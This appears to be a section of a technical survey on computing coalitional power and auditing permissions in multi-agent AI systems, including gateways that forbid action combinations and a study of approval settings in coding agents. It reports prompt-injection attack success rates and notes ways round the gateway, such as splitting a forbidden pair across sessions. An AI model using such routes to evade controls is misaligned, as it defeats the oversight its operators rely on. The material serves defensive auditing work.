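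We can derive the Rule 1 figures from these axioms without listing any orders. If B and R1 must both agree and R2 has no say, the first three axioms give B, R1 and R2 the figures 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Making {B, R2} a winning coalition as well turns this system into Rule 1. We can find the effect of that change by making it to Rule 2, under which all three agents must agree and each gets 1/3. Once {B, R2} can win, R1 no longer matters and the figures become 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The changes are +1/6 for B, −1/3 for R1 and +1/6 for R2. Adding them to 1/2, 1/2 and 0 gives the Rule 1 figures of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

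The Banzhaf index also satisfies transfer, and the same calculation works for it, except that three agents who must all agree get 1/4 each instead of 1/3. *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (2005) characterises the index by transfer, composition, and the requirement that no figure is negative and at least one is positive. Suppose three organisations decide by majority, and one of them settles its own vote by a majority of its three agents. Composition requires each of those agents' power to equal its power inside the organisation times the organisation's power outside. For the Banzhaf index, this gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is the agent's index in the combined vote. Multiplying the Shapley–Shubik figures gives 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but the agent's actual Shapley–Shubik index is 2/15.

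Another recent axiom separates the indices in the opposite direction. *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Haimanko, 2025) combines transfer and the standard dummy axiom with the requirement that, in at least one system where nobody has a veto, an agent's power equals its average power across the systems formed by removing one agent at a time. In a majority vote among three agents, an agent's index is 1/2 if either of the other two is removed and 0 if the agent itself is removed. The average is 1/3, which matches its Shapley–Shubik index in the full system but not its Banzhaf index, which is 1/2.

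An auditor should choose an index based on what the figure is for, rather than on how attractive the index's axioms are. *Which criteria qualify power indices for applications?* (2018) criticizes researchers for often starting from an index and then looking for reasonable axioms that fit it. Efficiency, which requires the figures to add up to 1, makes sense when the auditor has a fixed amount of something to divide, such as monitoring time. There is no reason to require it when the auditor wants to know how often an agent's decision makes a difference.

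### The probability of each coalition

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) surveys these indices as tools for explaining the outputs of AI models, where the players are a model's input features. It interprets the weights in the formulas as an assumption about which coalitions are likely or relevant. With three agents, the Banzhaf index gives a weight of 1/4 to each of the four coalitions an agent might join. The Shapley–Shubik index gives 1/3 to the empty coalition, 1/6 to each single-agent coalition and 1/3 to the pair.

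Neither set of weights accounts for shared ownership. The Owen value does, by counting only the orders in which members of the same group join one after another. Suppose B and R1 belong to one organisation and Rule 1 applies. Four of the six orders remain. B is pivotal in three of them and R1 in one, so R2's figure falls from 1/6 to 0. R2 has no power here because an organisation that controls both B and R1 can pay x whatever R2 does. If the two reviewers share an owner instead, B's figure falls to 1/2 and each reviewer gets 1/4. Ownership is usually easier to establish than the agents' preferences.

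The auditor could also replace the assumed weights with observed behaviour. Suppose B always proposes x and each reviewer independently approves 95% of proposals. R1's decision then matters 5% of the time under Rule 1, when R2 refuses, and 95% of the time under Rule 2, when R2 approves. R1's Banzhaf index was 1/4 under both rules because the index gives approval and refusal equal probability.

### From one result to the whole list

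An effectivity function covers every set of outcomes, and an agent may be decisive for some sets but irrelevant to others. In *Effectivity and Power*, Karos and Peters (2018) use axioms to develop a class of power indices for effectivity functions, for both finite and infinite sets of outcomes. These indices can take into account the issues to be decided, which an index for a single yes-or-no game cannot do. In related work on agents that control one another, Karos and Peters also develop a class of indices, using four axioms that leave room for further conditions. Axioms can therefore narrow the choice of formula but leave part of it to the analyst.

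A simple construction shows what remains to be chosen. For each set X of outcomes, call a coalition winning if it can force X, and compute the Shapley–Shubik index of agent i in that game, SS(i, X). Then choose weights w(X) that add up to 1 and take the average:

P(i) = sum over X of w(X) × SS(i, X),

leaving out the empty set and the set of all outcomes, for which nobody is ever decisive. Under Rule 1, B gets 2/3 and each reviewer 1/6 for every one of the six remaining sets, so the weights make no difference. The same is true of Rule 2, where each agent always gets 1/3.

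The weights affect how agents rank once the agents specialise. Suppose payments to x need R1's approval and payments to y need R2's. For {x}, B and R1 each get 1/2 and R2 gets 0. For {y}, B and R2 each get 1/2 and R1 gets 0. An auditor who gives most weight to x, because x may be a front company, ranks R1 above R2, while an auditor more worried about y does the reverse.

Karos and Peters apply their approach to the US legislative system, where the choice of issue has a similar effect. *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* (2017) models lawmaking as a yes-or-no game among the president, the vice president, senators and representatives. It proves that a senator always ranks above a representative, whichever power index we use. But the ranking reverses for the decision to impeach an official, because the House makes that decision alone and a senator is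 never decisive.

### Power in a workflow

Organisations often describe their procedures as workflows, in which one step makes the next possible. Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues propose four measures of agents' power in such workflows, partly to help audit AI agents, in *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*. They model a workflow as a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens sit in places and each action consumes tokens from some places and produces them in others. An action is possible only when the tokens it needs are there. The model also specifies which agents can perform each action.

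Two of the measures depend on the sequences of actions that the net allows. The *usability index* of agent a is

U(a) = (1/|S|) × sum over sequences in S, and over the steps in each sequence, of u(a, step),

where S is the set of sequences that never return to an earlier state. If a can perform the step, u is 1 divided by the number of agents who can, and otherwise it is 0. The *gatekeeper index* also multiplies each term by the share of all actions that the step immediately unlocks. The other two measures are Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf, where a coalition wins if its members can carry out every step of some sequence that reaches the goal.

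One of their test cases is Rule 1 in another form. Any agent can start or finish the task, but the task splits into two branches, one that needs agent a₃ and one that needs either a₁ or a₂. Agent a₃ has B's role, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 0.667 and its normalised Banzhaf index is 0.6, as calculated above for B. Its usability is only 0.403. The gatekeeper index is 0.333 for all three agents, so it does not reflect a₃'s greater power.

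A model of table football produces a complete reversal. The ball starts with a defender and passes to midfield and then to an attacker, who may score. For a team with four defenders, four midfielders and two attackers, Marino and colleagues report these figures per player:

| Player | Usability | Gatekeeper | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 0.153 | 0.125 | 0.052 | 0.057 |
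| Midfielder | 0.069 | 0.125 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Attacker | 0.056 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.213 |

Here the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf calculations use the probability that a coalition scores, instead of a 0 or 1 for losing or winning.

The usability ranking depends on whether unfinished attacks are counted. We can reproduce the figures by counting unfinished attacks of one or two steps along with complete ones, and dividing each attack's credit equally among its steps. The opening step then receives 61% of the credit, because every attack includes it. If we counted only complete attacks, each step would receive a third, so an attacker would get 1/6 and a defender 1/12. The gatekeeper index is also a poor guide, because the final step unlocks nothing. An agent whose only job is to release payments would score 0, although no payment could go through without it.

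All four measures assume that agents act as soon as they can. This assumption suits a workflow whose participants are committed to the design, but it leaves out a reviewer's power to refuse. The definition of a winning coalition is also weaker than alpha-effectivity, because it requires only that a successful sequence exists, not that outsiders are unable to block it. If R2 could cancel a payment that B and R1 had approved, B and R1 would still count as a winning coalition, although they could no longer force the payment.

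### Power as the range of goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how many different goals a person could achieve. They intend the measure as an objective for an AI system, which would try to increase people's power without guessing what they currently want. The power of person h in state s is

W(h, s) = log₂ of the sum over possible goals g of V(h, s, g)^ζ,

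where V is the probability that h would achieve g if h pursued it, and ζ is a number above 1. A person who can choose among k goals and be certain of achieving any of them has log₂ k bits of power, so two certain options are worth 1 bit. The exponent penalises unreliable options. With ζ = 2, a choice between two coin tosses, which together offer four possible results, is worth 0 bits.

The probabilities come from a detailed model of behaviour in which people act partly from habit, make mistakes, and have fixed beliefs about how others will behave. These beliefs may reflect social norms. When choosing, a person expects the AI system to take the worst action that it has not publicly ruled out. This assumption resembles the caution in alpha-effectivity and gives the system a reason to make commitments. The final figure uses the system's actual policy and its predictions of what other people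 will do.

Because people make mistakes, extra options can reduce their power. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably a person picks the right one. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six. By contrast, an effectivity function never loses an entry when a coalition gains an action.

They also tested the objective in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from part of the space. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. The measure can therefore guide useful behaviour in a simple setting with one person, but the test did not examine how well it would rank the members of a large organisation.

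In the purchasing system, the measure can rank agents that the classical indices treat as equal. Under Rule 2, suppose that the possible goals are x, y and h, that ζ = 2, and that agents make no mistakes. If both reviewers approve 95% of proposals, B can obtain x or y with probability 0.9025 each, or h for certain, which gives it 1.39 bits of power. If B always proposes x, R1 can obtain x with probability 0.95 or h for certain, which gives it 0.93 bits. If R1 instead approves only 10% of proposals, B's power drops to 0.03 bits while R1's stays at 0.93, so R1 ranks first. Both classical indices still rank the two agents equally, because the rules have not changed.

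### What each measure needs to know

None of these measures requires the agents' actual preferences, but some others do. In *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, Görlach and Motz (2023) measure a player's influence by how much changes in its preferences affect the outcome. They apply this measure to the EU's institutions by estimating a model of legislative bargaining. An auditor would need a similar model of the agents' bargaining, which is hard to build when the agents' aims are hidden. The measures that don't use preferences need other information instead.

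| Measure | Probabilities | Weights for outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | Every order of joining is equally likely | One result, chosen by the analyst |
| Banzhaf | Every coalition is equally likely | One result, chosen by the analyst |
| Average over an effectivity function | Every order of joining is equally likely | One weight for each set of outcomes |
| Usability and gatekeeper | None for coalitions; all counted sequences have equal weight | None |
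| Heitzig and Potham | A prediction of how everyone else will act | Every goal on the list counts equally |

Giving every outcome equal weight is still a choice. If the auditor splits the outcome "hold" into "hold and notify the vendor" and "hold silently", and B can choose between them, B's power in bits rises even though B has gained no new abilities.

Some comparisons need no probabilities or weights. Kurz describes a relation that ranks agent X at least as high as agent Y if every winning coalition containing Y but not X still wins when X replaces Y. Any index that weights coalitions only by their size must preserve this ranking. Under Rule 1, B ranks above both reviewers for every set of outcomes, so an auditor can report that B is the most powerful agent without choosing an index. The relation does not rank the two specialised reviewers across all outcomes, and any figure that puts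 one above the other reflects a judgement about which vendor matters more.

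## Computing coalitional power from a system's rules

An auditor who wants a list of powers usually starts with a permissions file and a description of the protocol. The permissions file alone is not enough. In the purchasing system, it would record that B may propose payments and that R1 and R2 may approve them, whether the system uses Rule 1 (one approval) or Rule 2 (both approvals). The protocol specifies how many approvals release the money, what each agent sees before it acts, and what the software does when messages conflict or fail to arrive.

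With both documents, the auditor can write down each agent's possible actions and the outcome of every combination. To find what a coalition can force, the auditor records the set of outcomes still possible under each of the coalition's joint actions. The smallest of these sets are the coalition's entries in the list.

In the purchasing system, this takes 12 look-ups for each coalition, or 84 for all seven. Twenty agents with two actions each have 1,048,576 combinations of actions and about as many coalitions, so the same method would take about 1.1 trillion look-ups.

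### The size of the list

With n agents and m outcomes there are 2ⁿ coalitions and 2ᵐ sets of outcomes, counting the empty ones, so a full table has 2ⁿ × 2ᵐ cells. The purchasing system's table has only 64. A table for 20 agents and three outcomes has more than eight million cells, and one for 20 agents and 20 outcomes has about 1.1 trillion.

Most of these cells are redundant. *Computational Complexity to Verify the Unstability of Effectivity Function* (Mizutani, Hiraide and Nishino, 1993) keeps only the smallest sets for each coalition and omits coalitions that can force only the full set. An auditor can also drop any entry that a coalition inherits from a smaller coalition. Under Rule 1, this leaves six entries: {h} for B, {h} for the two reviewers together, and {x} and {y} for each pair that contains B.

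The table compares these methods for the original system and a larger one with one buyer and 19 reviewers. The last row leaves out the full set, which every coalition can force.

| What the auditor stores | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | 1 of 19 approvals | 10 of 19 approvals | All 19 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for every coalition and set | 64 | 64 | 8,388,608 | 8,388,608 | 8,388,608 |
| Smallest sets for every coalition | 14 | 10 | 2,097,150 | 1,572,864 | 1,048,578 |
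| Only entries not inherited from a smaller coalition | 6 | 5 | 40 | 277,135 | 22 |

The rule that requires ten approvals still has a long list, because 92,378 different groups of ten reviewers can each complete a payment. But the reviewers are interchangeable, so the auditor needs to know only whether a coalition contains the buyer and how many reviewers it has, which reduces a million coalitions to 40 kinds.

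### Describing a system with formulas

Another way to avoid the long list is to store the rules as formulas and compute an entry only when it is needed. In a *Boolean game*, each agent controls some true-or-false variables and acts by choosing their values. *Effectivity functions and efficient coalitions in Boolean games* (Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and Lang, 2012) studies what coalitions can force in such games. Each variable belongs to exactly one agent, and a constraint can rule out some of an agent's combinations of values.

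For the purchasing system, let B control pₓ and p_y, which stand for proposing x and proposing y, with the constraint that they are not both true. R1 controls a₁ and R2 controls a₂, which stand for approval. The system pays x when the following formula is true:

- Rule 1: pₓ and (a₁ or a₂)
- Rule 2: pₓ and a₁ and a₂

A coalition can force a payment to x if it can set its own variables so that the formula is true for all values of the other variables. Under Rule 1, B and R1 can do this by making pₓ and a₁ true. Under Rule 2 they cannot, because the formula is false whenever a₂ is false.

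Bonzon and colleagues treat every permitted assignment of values as a separate outcome, so the purchasing system has 12 outcomes instead of three. B's three actions divide them into three groups of four, and each reviewer's two actions divide them into two groups of six. These seven groups determine the whole list, because the smallest sets a coalition can force are the overlaps of its members' groups. Bonzon and colleagues prove that a list comes from a Boolean game exactly when it meets four conditions: (1) it satisfies the conditions for a game form, (2) all the agents together can force every non-empty set, (3) each coalition's smallest sets divide all the outcomes into groups that don't overlap, and (4) a coalition's powers are exactly those its members obtain by combining their own. The three-outcome list for Rule 1 fails the third condition, because B's only smallest set is {h}, which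 leaves out x and y. The auditor therefore computes with the 12 detailed outcomes and merges them afterwards.

A formula also shows which agents can affect the outcome. Bonzon and colleagues call a variable relevant to a formula if every equivalent formula contains it. If a payment to x depends only on variables that B, R1 and R2 control, an auditor of a 20-agent system needs to check only the eight coalitions of those three agents for that payment, instead of about a million. A variable can appear in a formula without being relevant, as q does in "p and (q or not q)", so a text search of the rules may include agents that have no influence.

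A compact description may make each question harder to answer. In a Boolean game, deciding whether a coalition can guarantee that all its members reach their goals is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even with two agents and a coalition of one. To solve problems of this kind, a program searches for a joint action and, for each candidate, must also check that no reply from the other agents defeats it. No known algorithm handles all such cases in polynomial time.

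Approval systems are often much easier than this worst case. If an approval can never hinder a payment, the outsiders' most damaging reply is to refuse everything. The auditor can then evaluate the formula just once, with the coalition proposing and approving x and everyone else refusing. This works for the system with 19 reviewers, however many approvals it requires.

### Checking powers over several steps

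Formulas like these describe a single round. For a system that runs for many rounds, an auditor can draw a *state diagram*, which shows each state the system can be in and where each combination of actions leads. The auditor can then use software called a model checker to test whether the diagram has a given property.

In Pauly's *Coalition Logic*, [C]P means that coalition C can ensure P at the next step, whatever the other agents do. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman's *Alternating-time temporal logic* can also express what a coalition can eventually bring about, maintain forever, or maintain until something else happens. Questions about particular sequences of events may need the lists of paths discussed earlier.

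Suppose the purchasing system starts each day under Rule 2 and a hold begins another round. A configuration agent, A, can switch the system to Rule 1 from the next round on. An auditor asks whether A, B and R1 can ensure that x is eventually paid. The model checker starts from the state in which x has been paid and works backwards. It first adds the state in which Rule 1 applies, because B and R1 can force the payment from there. It then adds the state in which Rule 2 applies, because A can switch the rule while B proposes nothing. The day starts in that state, so the three agents can ensure the payment. B and R1 cannot ensure it on their own, because A may leave Rule 2 in place and R2 may refuse every proposal.

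The auditor can also ask whether R2 can prevent a payment to x forever. This time the program starts with all the states in which x has not been paid and removes those from which R2 cannot keep blocking the payment. It removes the Rule 1 state, where B and R1 can pay x without R2. It then removes the Rule 2 state, because A can move the system from there to Rule 1. R2 can therefore veto the payment in every round under Rule 2 but cannot block it forever, and a list covering only the first round would not show this.

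The time needed to check a question in alternating-time temporal logic grows in proportion to the number of arrows in the diagram and the length of the question. The main obstacle is usually the size of the diagram. Twenty agents with two actions each produce more than a million combinations of actions in every state, so an auditor has to leave out agents and details that do not affect the question. An omission can remove a real power from the results, as leaving out A would here.

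### Checking stability

Stability is harder to check than a single power because it concerns every possible preference profile. Mizutani, Hiraide and Nishino show that if the auditor knows the agents' rankings, a program can find out in polynomial time whether the core is empty. For each outcome, the program looks for a coalition on the list that can force something all its members prefer. The time is polynomial in the length of the stored list, which may already be very long. But 20 agents ranking three outcomes without ties have 6²⁰ possible profiles, about 3.7 quadrillion, so repeating the check for each one is infeasible.

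The alternative is to look for a cycle in the list itself. The simplest kind, a *strong cycle*, consists of coalitions that can each force a set of outcomes, where no two of the sets overlap and no agent belongs to every coalition. Any list with a strong cycle is unstable. Under Rule 1, the three pairs of agents form a strong cycle, which causes the empty core described earlier. Rule 2 is stable, so it has no strong cycle.

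Hans Keiding's acyclicity condition rules out a broader kind of cycle, and a list is unstable exactly when it contains such a cycle. Mizutani and colleagues proved that deciding whether a list contains one is NP-complete. They translated a standard hard problem, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a collection of clauses, into a list of powers. Each clause becomes an agent and each variable becomes an outcome. Each choice of true or false for a variable corresponds to a coalition of the agents whose clauses that choice does not satisfy. A strong cycle picks at most one value for each variable, and no agent belongs to all of the cycle's coalitions, so the chosen values satisfy every clause.

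Some of the lists in this proof give incompatible powers to coalitions with no common member, so no system could match those lists. The paper takes the result as a sign that realistic lists are also hard to check, but does not prove it. *Computational Complexity in the Design of Voting Rules* proves that deciding stability is also NP-complete for simple games, where a winning coalition can force any outcome and other coalitions can force none.

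Claims of instability are therefore easier to verify than claims of stability. If someone finds a cycle, an auditor can check it quickly. An operator who claims that a large system is stable should give evidence that is equally easy to check, such as a set of power and resistance shares that proves the list additive. If only coalition size matters and all outcomes are treated alike, Moulin's test needs one comparison per coalition size, or 20 for 20 agents.

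Bonzon and colleagues prove that the core is never empty in a Boolean game, where preferences have only two levels because an outcome either meets an agent's goal or does not. An outcome is in the core exactly when every coalition that can guarantee all its members' goals has at least one member whose goal the outcome already meets. Deciding whether a particular outcome is in the core is still difficult. The problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete, and Π₂ᵖ is the complement of Σ₂ᵖ, the class for deciding whether a coalition can force a goal.

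### Why reviewing agents one by one fails

Checking each agent separately can't replace these calculations, because it misses powers that agents have only in combination. Under Rule 1, neither B nor either of the two reviewers can force a payment to x alone, but B and R1 can force it together.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses a model with rules of the form "whoever has all of these capabilities can obtain that one", in which some capabilities are forbidden. A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules to it repeatedly never produces a forbidden one. The paper's theorem is that two safe sets can form an unsafe set when combined.

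The proof is an example with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. Only f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but the two agents together can obtain f. For instance, u₁ might be reading customer records, u₂ sending messages outside the company, and f sending the records outside.

A graph that connects capabilities in pairs cannot represent this rule. An arrow to f from either u₁ or u₂ would wrongly imply that this one capability is enough to obtain f. In such a graph, any path to f starts from one capability, so an agent with that capability could have reached f alone. Combining safe agents would therefore always appear safe. One can add an artificial node for "u₁ and u₂", but Spera points out that this node is not one of the system's capabilities.

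Spera acknowledges that the mathematical content is small. He calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and notes that the phenomenon was already known in logic and in models of concurrent systems, and that security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades. He claims the application to AI agents and the methods for auditing them as the new contributions. In the terms used here, the theorem is that a coalition may have powers that do not follow from its members' separate powers, as the purchasing system also shows.

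Rules with joint requirements seem to be common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 task records from two public benchmarks for tool-using agents. This figure concerns tools that need each other's results, and most such combinations may be harmless.

The same problem can arise in larger groups. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, analysed a five-agent architecture by hand and found that, from the starting state, no single agent could violate the requirement that a stopped workload stay stopped, but 10 of the 31 coalitions could. Reviewing pairs as well as single agents can still miss this problem, since under Rule 2 no pair can force a payment but all three agents together can.

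The auditor does not have to check every coalition separately. A coalition never loses a power by gaining a member, so if a large coalition lacks a power, every smaller coalition within it lacks that power too. In the system with 19 reviewers, if all the reviewers together cannot force a payment without the buyer, none of the 524,287 non-empty coalitions of reviewers can.

The auditor can also start with a coalition that has the dangerous power and check its members one at a time, removing each agent the coalition doesn't need to keep that power. The result is a *minimal sufficient coalition*, which can bring about the outcome but would lose that ability if any one member were removed. Starting from 20 agents, this takes 20 checks, but it may not find every such coalition. Under Rule 1, for example, removing R1 first leads to the coalition of B and R2 and misses the coalition of B and R1.

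For Spera's rules, each check takes time proportional to the size of the description, because the program keeps a count of each rule's missing requirements and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. But the model assumes that agents never lose a capability, so it cannot represent a reviewer who withdraws an approval or cancels a payment. The auditor needs a state diagram for those cases.

### Forbidding combinations of actions

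*Separation of duty* is an older safeguard against combined powers. It requires at least two people or agents to take part in a sensitive transaction, for example by preventing the one who requests a payment from approving it. In a list of powers, this means no single agent can force the payment, a condition that both purchasing rules meet. Separation of duty does not prevent two agents from colluding, and achieves little if one organisation controls both.

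In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proposes a related rule for AI agents that act for a user and delegate work to sub-agents. A gateway outside the AI model receives every request to use a tool. It records the types of action already taken in the session and refuses any request that would complete a forbidden combination. If reading confidential files and sending external messages form a forbidden pair, an agent may do either one but not both. The gateway can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a file, writing its contents elsewhere and then sending them through an internal channel.

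Muruaga proves that if every prohibited outcome requires at least one forbidden pair, no sequence of actions that the gateway allows can produce a prohibited outcome. The guarantee needs three assumptions:

- The set of forbidden combinations is complete. It must contain a required pair for every prohibited outcome.
- The gateway considers requests one at a time. Otherwise one sub-agent could ask to read a file while another asks to send a message, and the gateway might approve both before recording either.
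- The set of forbidden combinations stays the same throughout a session. The user's task may justify an exception, but it must be fixed before the session starts.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Muruaga tested the rule on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks that use hidden instructions to make an agent misuse its tools. The gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data when it had the complete set of pairs, but 39.9% of them succeeded when one pair was missing. On a second benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because two tools for exporting data were labelled in the test as tools for writing it. An auditor therefore has to check how the operator classifies actions as well as which combinations the operator forbids.

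The rule does not prevent harm that needs only one permitted action. In InjecAgent, 60.4% of the attacks that caused direct harm still succeeded with the complete set. The gateway also keeps a separate record for each session, so an attacker can read a file in one session and send it in another. This gap is serious when several organisations share a system, because if each organisation's agent works in its own session, two agents can divide a forbidden pair between them and neither record will contain both actions. To remove that power from the coalition, the operator would need a common record for all the sessions that can affect the same data.

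### When agents can change permissions

All these methods become harder to apply if agents can pass on rights or create new agents. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied this problem for users and programs that share a computer in *Protection in Operating Systems*. Their model has a table with a row for each agent and a column for each object, including files and the agents themselves. Each cell lists the agent's rights over the object, such as "read" or "own". Commands can change the table if certain rights are present. For example, the owner of a file can give another agent the right to read it.

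A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that did not contain it just before. Some leaks are intended, because sharing a file requires one. To check whether an owner can safely give away a right, Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted agents from the table and asking what the others could do. In effect, this tests the power of the coalition of untrusted agents, assuming the trusted ones will not help.

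Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether a right can leak. Their proof shows how a protection system can simulate any computer program. A row of agents, each owning the next, represents the program's memory. The agents' rights record the memory's contents and the program's current state. Commands carry out the program's steps and create another agent whenever it needs more memory. A particular right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will do so.

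The theorem does not prevent an auditor from proving that a particular system is safe, and algorithms exist for restricted classes of systems.

| Protection system | Can an algorithm decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| Any system in the model | No |
| No command creates agents or objects | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete if the commands vary |
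| The system of Jones, Lipton and Snyder | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

Harrison and colleagues call systems whose commands make only one change "not terribly realistic". Such a command cannot create a file and also make its creator the owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected part of the proof for this case, where it had wrongly assumed that rights only accumulate. The last row of the table comes from *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter on computer security. Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented their system in the same year as the general theorem. It lets agents create other agents, so undecidability depends on the form of the commands and not on creation alone.

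An AI system whose agents can start sub-agents and give them rights may therefore be impossible to check with a general method. An operator can avoid this by limiting the number of agents, but the check may still be slow. With 20 agents, 10 files and three kinds of right, the table has 20 rows and 30 columns. It has 1,800 possible entries and so 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 542 digits.

If the number of agents and files is fixed, the auditor can use a faster, more cautious test. Commands in this model check only whether rights are present, so having more rights never prevents an agent from using a command. The auditor can therefore ignore every deletion and repeatedly apply all the commands that add rights until nothing changes. In the example, this adds at most 1,800 entries. An agent can never acquire a right that this calculation does not give it. The test may raise false alarms,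 because some combinations of rights it finds may never exist at the same time. The auditor can then examine those combinations with a state diagram.

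## Inspection of deployed agent products

An auditor who calculates powers from a system's rules must first find those rules. In a commercial agent product, they are spread across permission settings, approval prompts and the code that connects them, and a setting's name may not describe their combined effect. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) determines from the software itself which groups of humans and AI agents can bring about which results. It covers three coding agents, products in which an AI model edits files and runs programs for a user: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Anomaly's OpenCode.

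Each product has a human user and a main assistant. The assistant can start further AI agents to do part of the work, and some settings add an AI reviewer that approves or refuses the assistant's requests.

### From source code to coalitions

Chen and colleagues first listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of credentials, deleting a file outside the project's folder or cancelling an order. Each entry specifies the starting conditions and the test for completion. For instance, replacing a credential counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does. Listed outcomes can occur together, unlike the outcomes of a game form, since an assistant can read one file and delete another. Each entry corresponds to a set of game-form outcomes, made up of all the final results in which the listed event has happened.

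The researchers applied the list to 13 configurations: three modes of Codex, two modes of OpenCode, and four modes of Gemini CLI, with each Gemini CLI mode examined both with and without an AI reviewer. For each configuration, they read a fixed version of the source code to identify the participants, the tools each one has, and where the software asks for approval. They then ran operations in controlled environments with synthetic data to confirm that particular routes lead to the outcome, and compared the routes to find the smallest groups that could complete each one. This produced 599 × 13 = 7,787 records.

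Chen and colleagues supplied each reviewer's approval as an input, so the reviewers made no decisions of their own. The tests checked whether the outcome followed from those approvals, whether the software requested anyone else's approval, and whether a smaller group could have produced the same outcome.

A coalition is *sufficient* for an outcome if the rules allow its members to bring about that outcome on their own. The records list only the minimal sufficient coalitions, which are those that would stop being sufficient if any member were removed. Because assistants can start and stop other agents, the participants change while a product runs. Chen and colleagues therefore collect the coalitions from every state that a configuration allows, and keep each one that is minimal in at least one state.

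Each record has stronger evidence that a group is sufficient than that no smaller group would be. A successful run shows that the group is sufficient, but the claim about smaller groups rests on an argument meant to rule out every other route, and such an argument can leave one out.

### Three measures

Chen and colleagues summarise the coalitions in three figures. Let L be the list of outcomes, |L| its length, and H(x) the collection of minimal sufficient coalitions for outcome x.

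- *System Authority* is the share of outcomes that some group can bring about: v = (number of x in L for which H(x) is not empty) / |L|.
- *Authority Separation* is the average number of participants required: m̄ = average of m(x) over those reachable outcomes, where m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition in H(x).
- *Principal Authority* is a score for each participant p: a(p) = (1/|L|) × sum over all x in L of 1/d(p, x), where d(p, x) is the size of the smallest coalition in H(x) that contains p. If no coalition in H(x) contains p, the term for x is 0.

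Suppose the list in the purchasing system has one entry, "pay vendor x". Rule 1 requires approval from one reviewer, and Rule 2 requires approval from both.

| For "pay vendor x" | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient coalitions | B and R1; B and R2 | B, R1 and R2 |
| System Authority | 1 | 1 |
| Authority Separation | 2 | 3 |
| Principal Authority of B | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Principal Authority of R1 and of R2 | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |

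Both systems can make the payment, but Rule 2 requires one more participant. Principal Authority gives B and R1 the same score under Rule 1, although B can act with either reviewer and R1 can do nothing without B. The Shapley–Shubik index gives B 2/3 and R1 only 1/6.

The scores tie because the formula uses only the size of the smallest coalition that contains an agent. Chen and colleagues derive the formula from three requirements. A participant in no minimal coalition scores 0, and one whose minimal coalitions all have k members scores 1/k. The score must also stay the same when further coalitions of the same size or larger are found. They identify this last requirement as the substantive assumption, since it means the score reflects a participant's best opportunity, however many others it has.

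For a real product, the calculation is just as short. In Codex's Ask mode, where the user approves requests, the assistant can bring about 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user. No group can bring about the remaining two. The assistant's Principal Authority is therefore

(318 × 1 + 279 × 1/2 + 2 × 0) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 = 0.764.

The user earns only the 279 halves, which gives 139.5 / 599 = 0.233.

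### What the settings change

The table gives the results for all 13 configurations. "Review" means that Gemini's optional AI reviewer is switched on.

| Configuration | Reachable outcomes | Needing one participant | Needing two | Needing three | Average required | Main assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
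| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Default, review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 | 0.603 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 | 0.364 |
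| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Yolo, review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 | 0.121 |
| Gemini Plan, review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 | 0.071 |

Codex's "Full Access" mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 that were already reachable, far fewer than its name suggests. The larger change is that 279 outcomes no longer need a reviewer, which raises the share of the list that the assistant can bring about alone from 53% to 100%.

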